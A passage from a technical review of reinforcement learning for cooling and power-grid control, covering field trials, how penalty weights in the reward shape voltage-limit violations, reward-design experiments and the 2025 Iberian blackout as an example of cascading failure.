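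Gamble and Gao report average energy savings of around 30% against past performance, up from 12% when direct control began. They kept Google's system within a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) leaves the system out of its confirmed cases of reinforcement learning because it may have been predictive control, in which a program uses a model to plan its actions. However, Luo and colleagues describe the reinforcement learning algorithm in their own trials as similar to Google's.

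Those later trials did explore live. Every five minutes, the learner evaluated up to 100,000 possible actions and discarded those predicted to break a limit. It usually chose the remaining action with the best predicted energy use, but 5% of the time, or about 14 times in a full day, it tried one that looked promising but had an uncertain outcome. The building's own control system could modify an unsafe command, and it automatically took back control if the learner broke a limit by more than the permitted amount or found no acceptable action. Trane's staff and the research team could also switch the learner off, and only Trane could switch it back on.

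Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the learner and Trane's existing controller for three months at each site. They compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand, and found energy savings of 9% at a university and 13% at a building with shops, restaurants, homes and a clinic. The learner kept most temperature and flow readings within their limits about as often as the existing controller did, but neither always did. The site allowed small violations, but the team found it very hard to get specific penalty values for them, so it kept the limits separate from the energy objective.

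Lazic and colleagues also explored on live equipment, but only at the start. Their program varied each fan and valve at random within a range based on past operation, and limited how far a setting could move in 30 seconds. They estimated that their best controller would reduce the cost of cooling the server floor by about 9%, but said a precise figure would need a longer trial.

Zhan and colleagues' controller did not explore. Over 2,000 hours of trials, it used 14% to 21% less cooling energy. Its reward combined energy use with penalties for high temperatures. These are a form of warning penalty because they begin to rise before the temperature reaches the threshold. With temperatures in degrees, the basic penalty is about 0.05 at three degrees below the threshold and 0.69 at the threshold. The trial shows that a controller trained with penalties can have a clean safety record on real equipment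 when it learns from logs and stays close to familiar conditions, but it does not show that penalties would have kept the controller safe if it had learned by exploring on that equipment. Zhan and colleagues compared their method with others on a small test system, with 22 servers and one cooling unit, because violations were unacceptable in the commercial data centre.

Learning in an occupied house affected people more noticeably. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) trained a controller to imitate past heating decisions, then let it adapt in the house for a month. It adjusted a heat pump's thermostat and used an estimated 20.9% less energy than a constant setting (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 38.3%). The occupants reported discomfort three times, once during the initial adaptation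 and twice around the middle of the trial. A predictive controller saved a similar 18.1% and kept the house acceptably comfortable. Mulayim and colleagues found only 43 days of earlier published trials of reinforcement learning in homes.

Su and colleagues collected further cases from industry:

- **Gas turbines:** Siemens Energy and the Dubai utility DEWA used a simulated copy of the equipment, together with reinforcement learning, to tune four turbines. They expect the system to lower emissions and cut outages by about a quarter.
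- **Coal plants:** The DeepThermal system learned from one to two years of logs and ran at four large power stations in China. In tests lasting 60 to 90 minutes, it raised combustion efficiency by up to 0.52%.
- **An office-scale building:** In 2020, controllers trained on a simulated copy took over heating and cooling in a 15,000-square-metre building in northern Europe. Spending on heating and cooling fell by 54%.
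- **Telecommunications sites:** The Canadian company TELUS and the Vector Institute reported a reduction of nearly 12% in annual electricity use in pilots at small data centres.

The first three of these controllers learned from simulations or logs before they ran on the equipment. DeepThermal trained entirely offline. Su and colleagues do not say whether the other three explored live, or who could overrule any of the four. The savings also warrant some caution because the trials used different baselines and many were short. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) warns of a bias in small trials of heating and cooling controls. For data centres, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployment has fallen behind algorithm development.

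None of the cases in Su and colleagues' collection controls the voltage or frequency of a power grid. Recent grid research still relies on simulated networks. *PowerZooJax* (2026), for example, is a new set of simulated tasks, one of which counts every half hour how many buses have a voltage outside 0.94 to 1.06 per unit.

Cooling is a safer place to start because temperatures usually change slowly enough for a conventional controller to take over, and some limits allow brief violations. Voltage control on a feeder can share some of these advantages, since a controller might act every three minutes and droop control could serve as the backup. Emergency control of the wider grid leaves much less time for correction. Su and colleagues put the required response time at 100 to 300 milliseconds, too short for a human operator to step in.

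## Why no fixed penalty weight suits every operating condition

A designer who trains in a simulator still has to choose the penalty weight λ. On the small feeder, crossing the limit lowers the total reward only when λ is above a threshold. This threshold changes with the energy price, the line's resistance and which devices can still respond.

On a system without randomness, a weight far above every likely threshold works, at least for the finished policy. On real feeders, clouds and customer demand vary unpredictably, so each weight produces a certain rate of violations and a certain energy loss. A heavier weight lowers the violation rate but wastes more energy, and it can make learning slower and less stable. Researchers who compared penalties on simulated grids found that the best choice differed between networks.

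### The threshold weight

On the small feeder, the voltage is v = 1.00 + 0.10p and the penalised reward is p − λ × max(0, v − 1.05), where p is the share of output fed in. Once the voltage is above 1.05 per unit, raising p by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the reward. It also adds 0.001 per unit to the excess voltage, which costs 0.001λ. The gain and the cost balance at λ = 10. More generally, for a linear penalty like this one,

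threshold weight = marginal reward ÷ voltage sensitivity.

In this example, each extra unit of feed-in adds 1 to the reward (the marginal reward) and 0.10 to the voltage (the sensitivity).

With λ = 9, full output earns 1 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.55 and half output earns 0.50, so the best policy holds the end of the line at 1.10 per unit all day. With λ = 11, full output earns 0.45, and the best setting is p = 0.5, at the limit. At λ = 10, every setting from 0.5 to 1 earns the same 0.50. A small error in the weight can therefore turn a policy with no violations into one with the largest violation the plant can cause.

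If the energy price doubles, the reward for feeding in becomes 2p and the threshold rises to 20. A thicker cable that halves the sensitivity to 0.05 has the same effect, because twice as much energy can then be fed in for each unit of excess voltage. With the substation at 1.00 per unit, such a cable would keep even full output within the limit. The table below therefore assumes that the operator has raised the substation voltage to 1.02 to help customers on another line. λ is 15 in each case.

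| Condition | Threshold weight | Best setting of p with λ = 15 | Resulting voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original feeder | 10 | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| Energy price doubled | 20 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Thicker cable, substation at 1.02 | 20 | 1 | 1.07 |

The threshold also depends on which device makes the final adjustment. Suppose a second plant of the same size stands close to the substation, where its full output raises the voltage at the end of the line by only 0.02. With the substation at 1.00, the feeder can safely carry the most energy when the near plant runs at full output and the far plant at 0.3. Any penalty weight above 10 produces this result, because the far plant makes the final adjustment.

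If the substation voltage rises to 1.04, the far plant has to shut down and the near plant has to drop to half output. The near plant now makes the final adjustment, so the relevant threshold is 1/0.02 = 50. A weight of 30, which was more than enough before, leaves the near plant at full output and the voltage at 1.06.

Economists call the reward gained by relaxing a limit by one unit the limit's shadow price. An optimal power flow solver typically recalculates shadow prices for each set of conditions. A fixed penalty weight λ has to be at least as large as the highest shadow price the learner will ever encounter.

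### Linear and squared penalties

For a linear penalty, every weight above the threshold gives the same best policy as the hard constraint. Mathematicians call such a penalty *exact*. If the threshold on a feeder never exceeded 50, a designer could set λ to 1,000, and without noise the best policy would stop at the limit under all conditions.

Many designers square the violation instead. The reward on the small feeder becomes

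p − λ × max(0, v − 1.05)².

The slope of a squared penalty is zero at the limit, so a small excess adds almost no penalty. The best policy raises the voltage until the marginal penalty, 2λ × 0.10 × excess, equals the marginal reward of 1, which happens at an excess of 5/λ per unit. This formula holds for λ of at least 100, because the plant cannot exceed the limit by more than 0.05. The voltage settles at 1.055 with λ = 1,000 and at 1.0505 with λ = 10,000. No finite weight removes the excess, and doubling the energy price doubles the excess.

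A squared penalty suits gradient-based training because its slope changes gradually at the limit. The slope also grows with the violation, so large excesses draw the strongest correction. Squaring gives many small violations less weight relative to one large one. Ten buses that are each 0.01 too high receive the same total penalty as one bus that is 0.10 too high if the penalty is linear, but only as much as one bus that is about 0.03 too high if it is squared.

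*OpenG2G* (2026), a simulation platform for coordinating AI data centres with the grid, includes a learner that changes how many requests each language model processes together. This alters the data centre's power use and hence the voltage on the feeder. The learner's reward includes a penalty of 5,000 times the square of any voltage excess, summed over every phase of every bus. On a 13-bus feeder, an excess of 0.01 on one phase brings a penalty of 0.5, the same as for doubling or halving one model's batch of requests. An excess of 0.001 brings a penalty of only 0.005, so the learner gains little by removing it.

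The developers tuned the weights separately for each feeder. For a 123-bus feeder, they kept the voltage weight at 5,000 but divided the output weight by five, doubled the switching weight, and multiplied the delay weight by ten. Changing the other weights alters the voltage penalty's relative strength, just as changing λ would. The tuning shows how much adjustment a fixed penalty can involve, though it doesn't prove that shared weights would have failed.

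### How a weight becomes a rate of violations

When p has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best policy at λ = 100 keeps some distance from the limit but still crosses it on one step in ten, as in the earlier example. The same reasoning gives the crossing rate for any penalty weight.

At the best average setting, the reward from feeding in slightly more equals the extra penalty on the steps already over the limit:

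1 = 0.10λ × (share of steps over the limit).

The share is therefore 10/λ, the threshold weight divided by the weight in use. The average setting follows from the normal distribution. For a share of 1%, the average must be 2.33 standard deviations below 0.5.

| λ | Share of steps over the limit | Steps over per day | Average setting of p | Total fed in per day | Average penalty on a step over the limit |
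|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 48 | 0.37 | 178 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 4.8 | 0.27 | 128 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.19 | 92 | 28 |

Each tenfold increase in the penalty weight λ cuts violations by 90% and the energy delivered by about 28%. A feeder without noise could deliver 240 units of energy a day with no violations.

The share of steps over the limit rises with the price of energy. If the price doubles, the threshold weight doubles to 20, and a weight of 1,000 leaves 2% of steps over the limit instead of 1%. A fixed weight therefore allows the most violations when energy is most valuable. The size of the noise does not affect the share. If its standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.02, a weight of 1,000 still leaves 1% of steps over the limit at the original price, but the average setting rises to 0.45.

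The designer could cancel this effect by multiplying λ by the current price, which a controller usually knows. The sensitivity is harder to correct for, because it changes with switching and with the output of other devices.

Some of these violations remain after the designer turns off exploration. Suppose clouds and customers shift the voltage with a standard deviation of 0.01 per unit before the controller can respond. This has the same effect as noise of 0.1 in p, so the table also describes the best policy after installation. Violations remain even if the disturbance is bounded and some other policy would avoid them entirely. For example, if the disturbance is equally likely to take any value between −0.02 and 0.02, an average voltage of 1.03 is always safe. With λ = 1,000, the best penalised policy averages 1.0304 and breaks the limit on 1% of steps. It never exceeds the limit by more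 than 0.0004 per unit, which would rarely matter in practice but violates a hard constraint.

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, proved a related bound for whole runs. Their method adds the cost so far to the learner's state and penalises only runs that exceed a budget. The chance that the best policy exceeds the budget is at most α if

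λ ≥ (Ψ* − Ψ̄) / (α × budget),

where Ψ* is the highest expected reward without any limit and Ψ̄ is the highest when no run may exceed the budget.

On the small feeder without noise, suppose each step over the limit has a cost of 1 and the budget is ten such steps a day. Full output all day earns 480, while full output for ten steps and half output for the other 470 earns 245. The difference is 235, so a weight λ of 235/(0.05 × 10) = 470 is enough to keep the chance of exceeding the budget below 5%. If the price doubles, both rewards double and the formula gives 940. As in the table, the guaranteed upper limit on that chance falls in proportion to 1/λ. The calculated weight can be much larger than necessary, and a designer needs both rewards to calculate it, which means largely solving the problem first.

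### What heavy weights do to learning

The table describes the best policy for each weight, but the learner still has to find it. A large weight makes this harder because the learner gets most of its information about the limit from a few extreme rewards.

With λ = 1,000, the best policy breaks the limit on 1% of steps. If each update uses a batch of 100 steps, about 37% of batches contain no violation. In those batches the reward rises with p, so the update tends to raise the setting. The other batches contain one or more penalties averaging 3.4, about 13 times the ordinary reward, and push the setting down sharply. With λ = 10,000, about 90% of batches contain no violation, and the average penalty is nearly 150 times the ordinary reward. The setting can then rise for many updates before a large correction. Larger batches and smaller updates reduce the swings but require more data or more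 training time.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) measured the trade-off in a small simulated maze with a patch of lava. The learner earned 1 for reaching a goal and lost 0.1 at every step, and a quarter of its moves were random. The researchers varied the penalty for entering the lava between 0 and 5 and trained the learner for 10,000 episodes, averaging the results over 70 runs. With small penalties, the learner failed more often after training, and large penalties made training take longer.

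A heavy penalty can also make the learner too cautious. Akter and Nazaripouya warn that an excessive weight restricts exploration in voltage control. A learner whose early attempts bring large penalties may settle on actions that avoid them without doing anything useful. This may be one reason the penalised spaceships in Dalal and colleagues' experiment never learned a reasonable policy. Ending each episode at a violation also contributed.

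On the small feeder, feeding in nothing can be the best policy if the penalty covers every deviation from nominal voltage. With a linear penalty, the reward is p − λ × 0.10p, so the best policy feeds in everything for any weight below 10 and nothing for any weight above 10. With a squared penalty, the best setting is p = 50/λ. A weight of 100 happens to put the voltage exactly at the limit, while a weight of 1,000 cuts the energy to a tenth of the safe amount. These penalties apply throughout the normal range, so unlike a penalty on violations alone, they don't become harmless above some threshold weight.

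### Several limits in one reward

A grid controller has to respect voltage limits, line loading limits and device ratings, which are all in different units, and the penalty weight has to change with the unit. A threshold weight of 10 for voltage in per unit becomes 0.1 if the designer measures the excess in percent. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports this effect in a test where a learner explores a grid of squares with holes. After the researchers reduced the cost of falling into a hole, the learner needed a larger penalty weight for similar results.

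Some designers multiply the sum of all violations by a single λ. *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization for Power Distribution System Restoration* (Dolatyabi, Farajzadeh Bavil and Khodayar, 2025) does this for learners that open and close switches after a blackout. Its penalty adds violations of voltage limits, line ratings, generator limits and the balance between supply and demand. If such a sum mixed kilowatts with per-unit voltages, a shortfall of 10 kilowatts would count 100 times as much as a voltage 0.10 per unit too high, so the scaling of each violation matters as much as λ.

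Dolatyabi and colleagues make a good argument for penalties. Blocking forbidden switching actions, or ending the episode after one, can disrupt learning, while a penalty that grows with the violation lets the learner tell which of two bad actions is closer to acceptable. On a 123-bus feeder, their learners restored about 2,294 of the 2,400 kilowatts available, with similar results across five random seeds. Their performance measures cover restored power, consistency, response time and training time, but not the violations that remain.

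Another approach is to rank the limits. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-Converging Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Dispatch of Large-Scale Power Systems*, assign each kind of failure its own range of rewards:

- **No solution to the power-flow equations:** −1,000.
- **Generators out of step after a fault:** between −999 and −500, and lower the longer the instability lasts within the simulation.
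- **Voltages, generators or lines outside their limits:** between −499 and 0.
- **No violation:** a positive reward that increases as the cost of generation falls.

A cheaper schedule can never make up for a violation under this reward, whatever the price of energy. In 10,000 new scenarios, the method, which used an ensemble of five trained learners, found acceptable settings in 99.8% of cases on a 39-bus system and in all cases on a 710-bus system. Its average reward was 96% to 97% of what a much slower search method achieved.

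The ranges still require hand-set weights for the individual violations, and they cap each penalty. Once the penalty for a voltage violation reaches −499, it stays there even if the violation gets worse. The ranking also treats the smallest loss of synchronism as worse than the largest overload, which may be reasonable in an emergency but is a decision for the grid operator.

### Changing the reward on two grid tasks

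Wolgast and Nieße (2024), in *Learning the Optimal Power Flow*, tested how the reward affects a learner that imitates an optimal power flow solver. In their voltage-control task, the learner sets the reactive power of five generators on a 59-bus network to reduce losses and payments for reactive power. In their dispatch task, it sets the output of 42 generators on a 372-bus network to minimise cost. They trained DDPG ten times with each reward and tested it on 6,720 grid states not used in training.

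They compared two ways of combining operating cost J with the penalty P, a weighted sum of the violations. In a *summed* reward, the learner always receives −J − P. In a *replaced* reward, it receives −J + k if every limit holds and −P otherwise. The constant k is meant to make every permitted state more rewarding than any violation, so that the learner can't gain reward by violating a limit to lower the operating cost.

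The experiments with the summed reward used penalty weights of 500 and 5,000 in voltage control, and 10,000 and 100,000 in dispatch. The experiments with the replaced reward based k on either the average or the worst operating cost in 1,000 random trials.

On both tasks, learners trained with the summed reward and the lighter weight came closest to the solver's operating cost but broke the limits most often. In voltage control, they violated limits in about 1.2% of test states. Learners trained with the replaced reward and the worst-case k had the fewest violations overall but the worst operating cost. Their results were also unreliable in the dispatch task, where two of the ten learners broke limits in 26% and 69% of the test states.

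The two remaining rewards ranked differently on the two tasks. In voltage control, the summed reward with the heavier weight beat the replaced reward with the average k on both cost and violations. In dispatch, their violation rates were almost equal, at 0.126% and 0.097%, a difference of about two test states. But the replaced reward led to much lower operating costs and more consistent results.

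Wolgast and Nieße attribute this to the relationship between operating cost and violations. They applied 1,000 random actions to random grid states on each task. In voltage control, the correlation between operating cost and violations was +0.78, so cheaper actions also tended to respect the limits, and both terms of a summed reward push the learner in the same direction. In dispatch, the correlation was −0.42, so cheaper actions tended to break limits. With a summed reward, the learner then favours whichever term has more weight and sacrifices the other. With a replaced reward, it learns to satisfy the limits first and then reduce the cost.

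Two tasks are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in size and number of generators. But the explanation matches the small feeder, where more energy always raises the voltage. The correlation could also change on a single network. Solar output can worsen an overvoltage at noon and relieve an undervoltage in the evening, so the same action can make cost and safety conflict at one hour and align at another.

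### Searching for a better reward

Wolgast and Nieße followed this with an automated search in *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (2025). An optimisation program varied 15 features of the training set-up, including the penalty weight, the rewards for permitted and forbidden states, the measurements available to the learner and the training data. The program tried 100 designs on each of five tasks. For comparison, they ran the design recommended by their earlier study with five penalty weights.

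The search scaled the operating cost and the penalty to similar sizes, then gave the penalty a share β of the total weight and the cost the rest. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore multiplies the penalty's weight relative to the cost by 81. Across the five tasks, a high β reduced violations and raised operating cost. For the hand-made design, the β that best balanced the two was 0.5 in dispatch but 0.1 in voltage control.

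Changing the weight barely helped in a third task, where the learner had to cut commercial customers' demand as cheaply as possible while relieving overloaded lines. With all five weights, the hand-made design stayed at the low-cost end of the results and did not reliably keep within the limits. Some automated designs found permitted settings in up to 7% more cases than the conventional solver.

Wolgast and Nieße attribute this improvement mainly to the training data. The hand-made design used only realistic records, while the successful designs added many randomly generated grid states. A heavier weight increases the penalty for violations that occur in the training data, but it does not add situations missing from that data.

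On all five tasks, the search matched or beat the hand-made design, which is good evidence that a designer with a simulator doesn't have to guess. The results transferred less well between algorithms. The search chose its designs using DDPG, and Wolgast and Nieße then used them to train soft actor-critic. In dispatch, soft actor-critic stayed within the limits almost perfectly but had the worst operating cost of the four combinations they compared. In voltage control, its violations varied widely between runs. A reward that suits one algorithm may therefore need retuning for another, even on the same grid.

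### Different penalty shapes for different networks

Wang and colleagues compared three penalty shapes for controlling voltage through solar inverters. All three penalize any deviation from nominal voltage, even within the permitted range. One grows in proportion to the deviation and another with its square. The third is shaped like a bowl, shallow near nominal voltage and steep outside the permitted range.

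The proportional penalty rewards the learner for correcting even harmless deviations, which can waste reactive power. The squared penalty is gentler near nominal voltage but may be slow to guide the learner back after the voltage crosses a limit. Wang and colleagues designed the bowl-shaped penalty to avoid both problems.

They trained seven algorithms with each shape on three networks, then compared the median share of time steps with every voltage in range and the median power loss.

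| Network | Inverters | Best shape overall | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 buses | 6 | Proportional | Most steps with every voltage in range |
| 141 buses | 22 | Bowl | High share of steps in range with low losses |
| 322 buses | 38 | Squared | Most steps in range and lowest losses |

On the 141-bus network, the proportional penalty kept the voltages in range most often but caused the highest losses. The squared penalty kept them in range least often on the two smaller networks, including this one, but did best on the largest. Wang and colleagues suggest that the squared penalty's gentler slope helps many separately controlled inverters adapt to one another.

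The experiment cannot confirm this explanation, because the networks also differ in layout, voltage levels and amount of solar power. The medians also hide large differences among the seven algorithms. Still, the inverters had the same task and limits on every network, and the best penalty for either smaller network was not the best for the largest.

### The case for a large enough penalty

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) provides the strongest theoretical support for fixed penalties. It considers systems without randomness in which some states count as failure, such as a crash. In some other states failure is already unavoidable, as when a vehicle is too close to a wall to stop in time. The paper proves that if failure always follows within a fixed number of steps of becoming unavoidable, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy avoids failure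 wherever possible and earns as much reward as any safe policy can. Raising the penalty further does not change these policies.

For time in discrete steps, a sufficient penalty is anything above

p* = [ R(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + Δ/γ − V ] / γᵀ.

R is the highest reward per step once failure is unavoidable. V is the lowest total reward that the best safe policy earns from any state where failure is still avoidable. Δ is the highest reward for a single step on a path to certain failure, minus the lowest reward for a single step that keeps failure avoidable.

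The division by γᵀ accounts for the delay before the penalty arrives. When the battery on the small feeder charges too early, the voltage violation follows 20 steps later. This delay multiplies the required penalty by 1.2 if the discount factor is 0.99, by about 8 if it is 0.9, and by more than 27,000 if it is 0.6.

The penalty required also depends on how the reward is defined. Massiani and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that would keep a simplified satellite from crashing or drifting out of radio range. With a reward of 1 for holding the correct orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When they instead rewarded the satellite for being near the right distance at any speed, the minimum was 111. When they deducted reward for high speed and thruster use, it was 136. The first change rewards some states that lead to a crash, and the second makes some safe states less attractive,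 though a designer might expect both to help.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a simpler rule for a learner that receives −C at every step after a failure, for ever:

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest ordinary rewards and H is the number of steps within which an unsafe action leads to failure. With rewards between 0 and 1 and H = 20, a penalty of 0.23 per step is enough for γ = 0.99, and 7.3 for γ = 0.9. A designer can often put bounds on these quantities without knowing the whole system. The difficult one is H, which requires some knowledge of how failures develop.

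Randomness raises the requirement. Nangue Tasse and colleagues derived a penalty for tasks with chance events that end at either a goal or a failure. Apart from a minimum equal to the worst ordinary reward, its size is

(r_max − r_min) × D / C,

where D is the longest expected time to reach an end point. C measures how much the learner's choices affect the chance of a safe ending, from 0 for no influence to 1 for full control. If rewards range from −1 to 0 and a task can take 20 steps, the penalty is 20 with full control and 200 when C is 0.1. Above this level, the optimal policy has the lowest possible probability of failure, which may still be greater than zero. Because D and C are hard to calculate, they also propose a way to estimate the penalty during training.

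These results show that a penalty can make a policy safe, consistent with the experiment by Yun, Li and Azizan, in which a heavily penalised vehicle stayed within its limits in every test. They apply most directly to failures that end the run, such as a grid collapse, but Massiani and colleagues note that their theorem extends to recoverable failures if the penalty is larger.

Ordinary grid disturbances are a more serious problem because they may leave no policy that can rule out failure. In that case, Massiani and colleagues expect the penalty to make the policy worse at its main task. They also show that a fixed penalty is a poor way to permit a small, chosen amount of risk. In their example, the best permitted policy takes a risky action 10% of the time. The learner always takes that action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, the reward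 is the same however often it takes the action. The small feeder without noise behaves the same way at λ = 10.

### Violations on the way to a safe policy

All these theorems describe an optimal policy, which a learner reaches only after its value estimates are accurate. Massiani and colleagues say they do not address how to learn safely. They also leave open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network approximates the values, as it does in nearly all grid research. Correcting such a network's estimate for a dangerous state can also change its estimates for safe ones.

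A heavier weight also has no effect until the first violation, and the theorems do not limit how many violations follow before the learner finds a safe policy.

Automated search does not address limit violations during training either. Wolgast and Nieße scored each design by testing its policy after 25,000 to 40,000 training steps, and they did not count these violations in the score. The search also multiplies exploration, because it trained three learners for each of the 100 designs, for a total of 12 million steps per task. A real feeder taking one step every three minutes would need about 68 years to provide that much experience, and many of the designs tested would be poor.

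## Why a good average does not keep a grid within its limits

Reinforcement learning maximises an average, so the policy with the highest expected penalised reward can still break a hard constraint if it does so rarely.

Suppose the reward function for the small feeder subtracts 1,000 for every step that breaks the voltage limit, whatever the size of the excess. A cautious policy feeds in 0.35 of the plant's output on average and never breaks the limit. A riskier policy feeds in 0.46 and breaks it once in 10,000 steps. The penalty lowers the riskier policy's average reward by 1,000/10,000 = 0.1 per step, to 0.36. This is still above 0.35, so the algorithm selects the riskier policy. At three minutes per step, that policy breaks the limit about once every three weeks.

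Any gain above 0.1 per step outweighs this penalty. If the penalty were a million, the extra 0.11 per step would outweigh it only if violations happened no more than about once in 52 years, which some operators might accept. But a penalty that large makes training erratic again, as heavy weights do, and the learner might need decades of simulated time to encounter the violation even once.

### What the average score leaves out

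A short test will usually make the riskier policy look even better. Over ten days, or 4,800 steps, it has a 62% chance of breaking no limit, in which case it scores 0.46 against the cautious policy's 0.35. A single violation would lower its score to 0.25, so the ranking depends on whether one happens to occur during the test.

Stating the limit separately from the reward doesn't solve this if the limit still applies to an average. *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang, 2022) examines a common version in which the cost is the distance from the limit, negative inside it and positive outside. Safe steps can then cancel unsafe ones. On the small feeder, nine steps at 1.04 per unit and one at 1.14 have an average cost of zero, which meets a constraint that the average cost not exceed zero.

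The penalty max(0, v − 1.05) counts only the excess, so voltages below the limit no longer cancel those above it. Requiring an average excess of exactly zero would be as strict as a hard constraint, because a quantity that is never negative can average zero only if it is always zero. But designers usually allow a small positive average excess, and a learner working from samples can't distinguish an average of zero from a very small one.

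Discounting makes the average an even weaker safeguard. With γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps of a run carry 63% of the total weight. If each run starts at midnight, a violation at six in the evening counts less than 3% as much as one at the start. Starting runs at random times of day corrects this imbalance, but Tabas and colleagues point out a more general problem: the mean of a distribution gives no information about its extremes.

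### How one violation can spread

Extremes matter on a grid because protective relays disconnect equipment when voltage, current or frequency passes a threshold, often after a short delay. This protects the equipment, but each disconnection changes the voltages and power flows elsewhere, which can push other equipment past its own threshold.

On 28 April 2025, a sequence of this kind blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. More than 50 million people lost power, some for up to 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Reinforcement learning was not involved. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, convened the official investigation. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) lists slow manual switching, unsuitable generator settings and weak voltage control by conventional power stations among the causes.

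The morning had been ordinary, apart from two episodes in which power swung back and forth across the network. Operators damped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. That left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Just after 12:32 it began to climb quickly. Many solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power, which holds voltage down, but only in fixed proportion to their output. When they reduced output, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose further. Then the disconnections began:

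| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
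| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the system collapses |

Each disconnection further reduced the grid's absorption of reactive power and raised the voltage again. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that overvoltage protection caused some of the early disconnections, but that the panel could not establish what caused most of them.

The sequence took 27 seconds from the first disconnection. A controller that acts every three minutes would probably have made no decisions in that time. Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers to stop the frequency from falling, worked as designed but did not stop the collapse, because the underlying problem was high voltage and disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage.

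Operators had very little room between normal conditions and disconnection. Spain's rules let the 400-kilovolt network reach 435 kilovolts, or about 1.09 per unit, and required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. Some owners had set their protection lower than the rules allowed. When the transformer near Granada disconnected, the voltage on its transmission side was 417.9 kilovolts, according to ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a set of slides on the panel's earlier factual report. That is 1.045 per unit, so a reward that penalised voltages above 1.05 would not have penalised the voltage there.

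A per-step penalty also gives the same score to two violations of equal size, even if one passes harmlessly and the other starts a cascade. If the simulator has no relays, the voltage recovers in both cases, so the learner cannot discover the difference. Averaging loses even more information, because a year with one step at 1.15 per unit and no other violation has an average excess of less than 0.000001 per unit.

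A designer can partly address this by simulating the relays and penalizing a collapse heavily. Henry and Ernst, for example, set a penalty of 20,000 for a collapsed grid. On the reward scale of the small feeder, however, a gain of 0.1 per step would outweigh that penalty if the grid collapsed less often than once in 200,000 steps, or about 14 months (ignoring the reward lost while the power is off).

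The same arithmetic applies to reserves. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Holding a reserve lowers the reward a little at every step and helps only in a rare emergency. If it lowers the reward by 0.01 per step and prevents one collapse in 20 years, the penalty for a collapse has to exceed about 35,000 before keeping the reserve increases the total reward. If no such emergency occurs in the training data, the learner gets more reward by giving up the reserve, however large the penalty is.

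### Limits that tolerate a brief excess

Su and colleagues say that constraints on totals or averages suit planning, storage and load scheduling, where short deviations do no harm if the long-term figure is acceptable. They add that some voltage and line limits can also be exceeded temporarily, but that most constraints on a power system must hold at every instant.

A power line can tolerate a brief overload, so its loading can be limited on average, but the averaging period has to match how quickly the line heats up. A line that runs at half its rating for 22 hours and at one and a half times its rating for two hours has an average loading of 0.58 of its rating for the day, but two hours is long enough for the line to overheat. An average over the last few minutes would reveal the overload.

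The European frequency rules limit both how many minutes per year the frequency can be outside the standard range and how far it can deviate. A learner that only had to meet the yearly limit could use up all of those minutes in one severe event.

Researchers differ on whether voltage violations can be tolerated. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists voltage with vehicle collisions as a case where a single violation can be catastrophic, while Wang and colleagues chose feeder voltage for their experiments because it tolerates some error. Both can be right, because a slightly high voltage on one feeder may only wear out appliances sooner, whereas a high voltage across a transmission network can disconnect several power stations within seconds. High voltage on a feeder can also become dangerous when many rooftop inverters share a disconnection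 threshold. In Spain, small solar systems appear to have switched themselves off as the voltage rose, and the grid then had to supply their owners' demand.

### A penalised policy on a nine-bus network

Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, tested whether a penalised policy that stays within a limit by the end of training continues to do so. They simulated a nine-bus network with three conventional generators, three randomly varying loads, and three controllable sources such as batteries. The learner adjusted the power from the controllable sources every 0.05 seconds to keep the frequency steady. It also had to keep each generator's rotor angle within 0.1 radians (about 5.7 degrees) of its normal value.

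They trained two policies with DDPG for 200 episodes of 100 steps each. Each episode covered five seconds, so training covered less than 17 minutes of grid operation. One policy was penalized by λ times the total violation, with λ tuned by hand. The other could choose only actions that kept the system in a region where a safe next action was always available.

The penalised policy exceeded the angle limit early in training. The excess then shrank, and by the end of training the policy was meeting the limit, but it exceeded the limit again in a later test. The restricted policy stayed within the limit throughout training and in the test, which used the same starting point and disturbances for both policies.

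The ordinary cost, which the learner was minimising, also discouraged large angles, because it included 1,000 times the square of each generator's angle. A generator at the limit therefore added 10 to the cost at each step, before any penalty. The violation in testing happened even though both the ordinary cost and the penalty favoured smaller angles.

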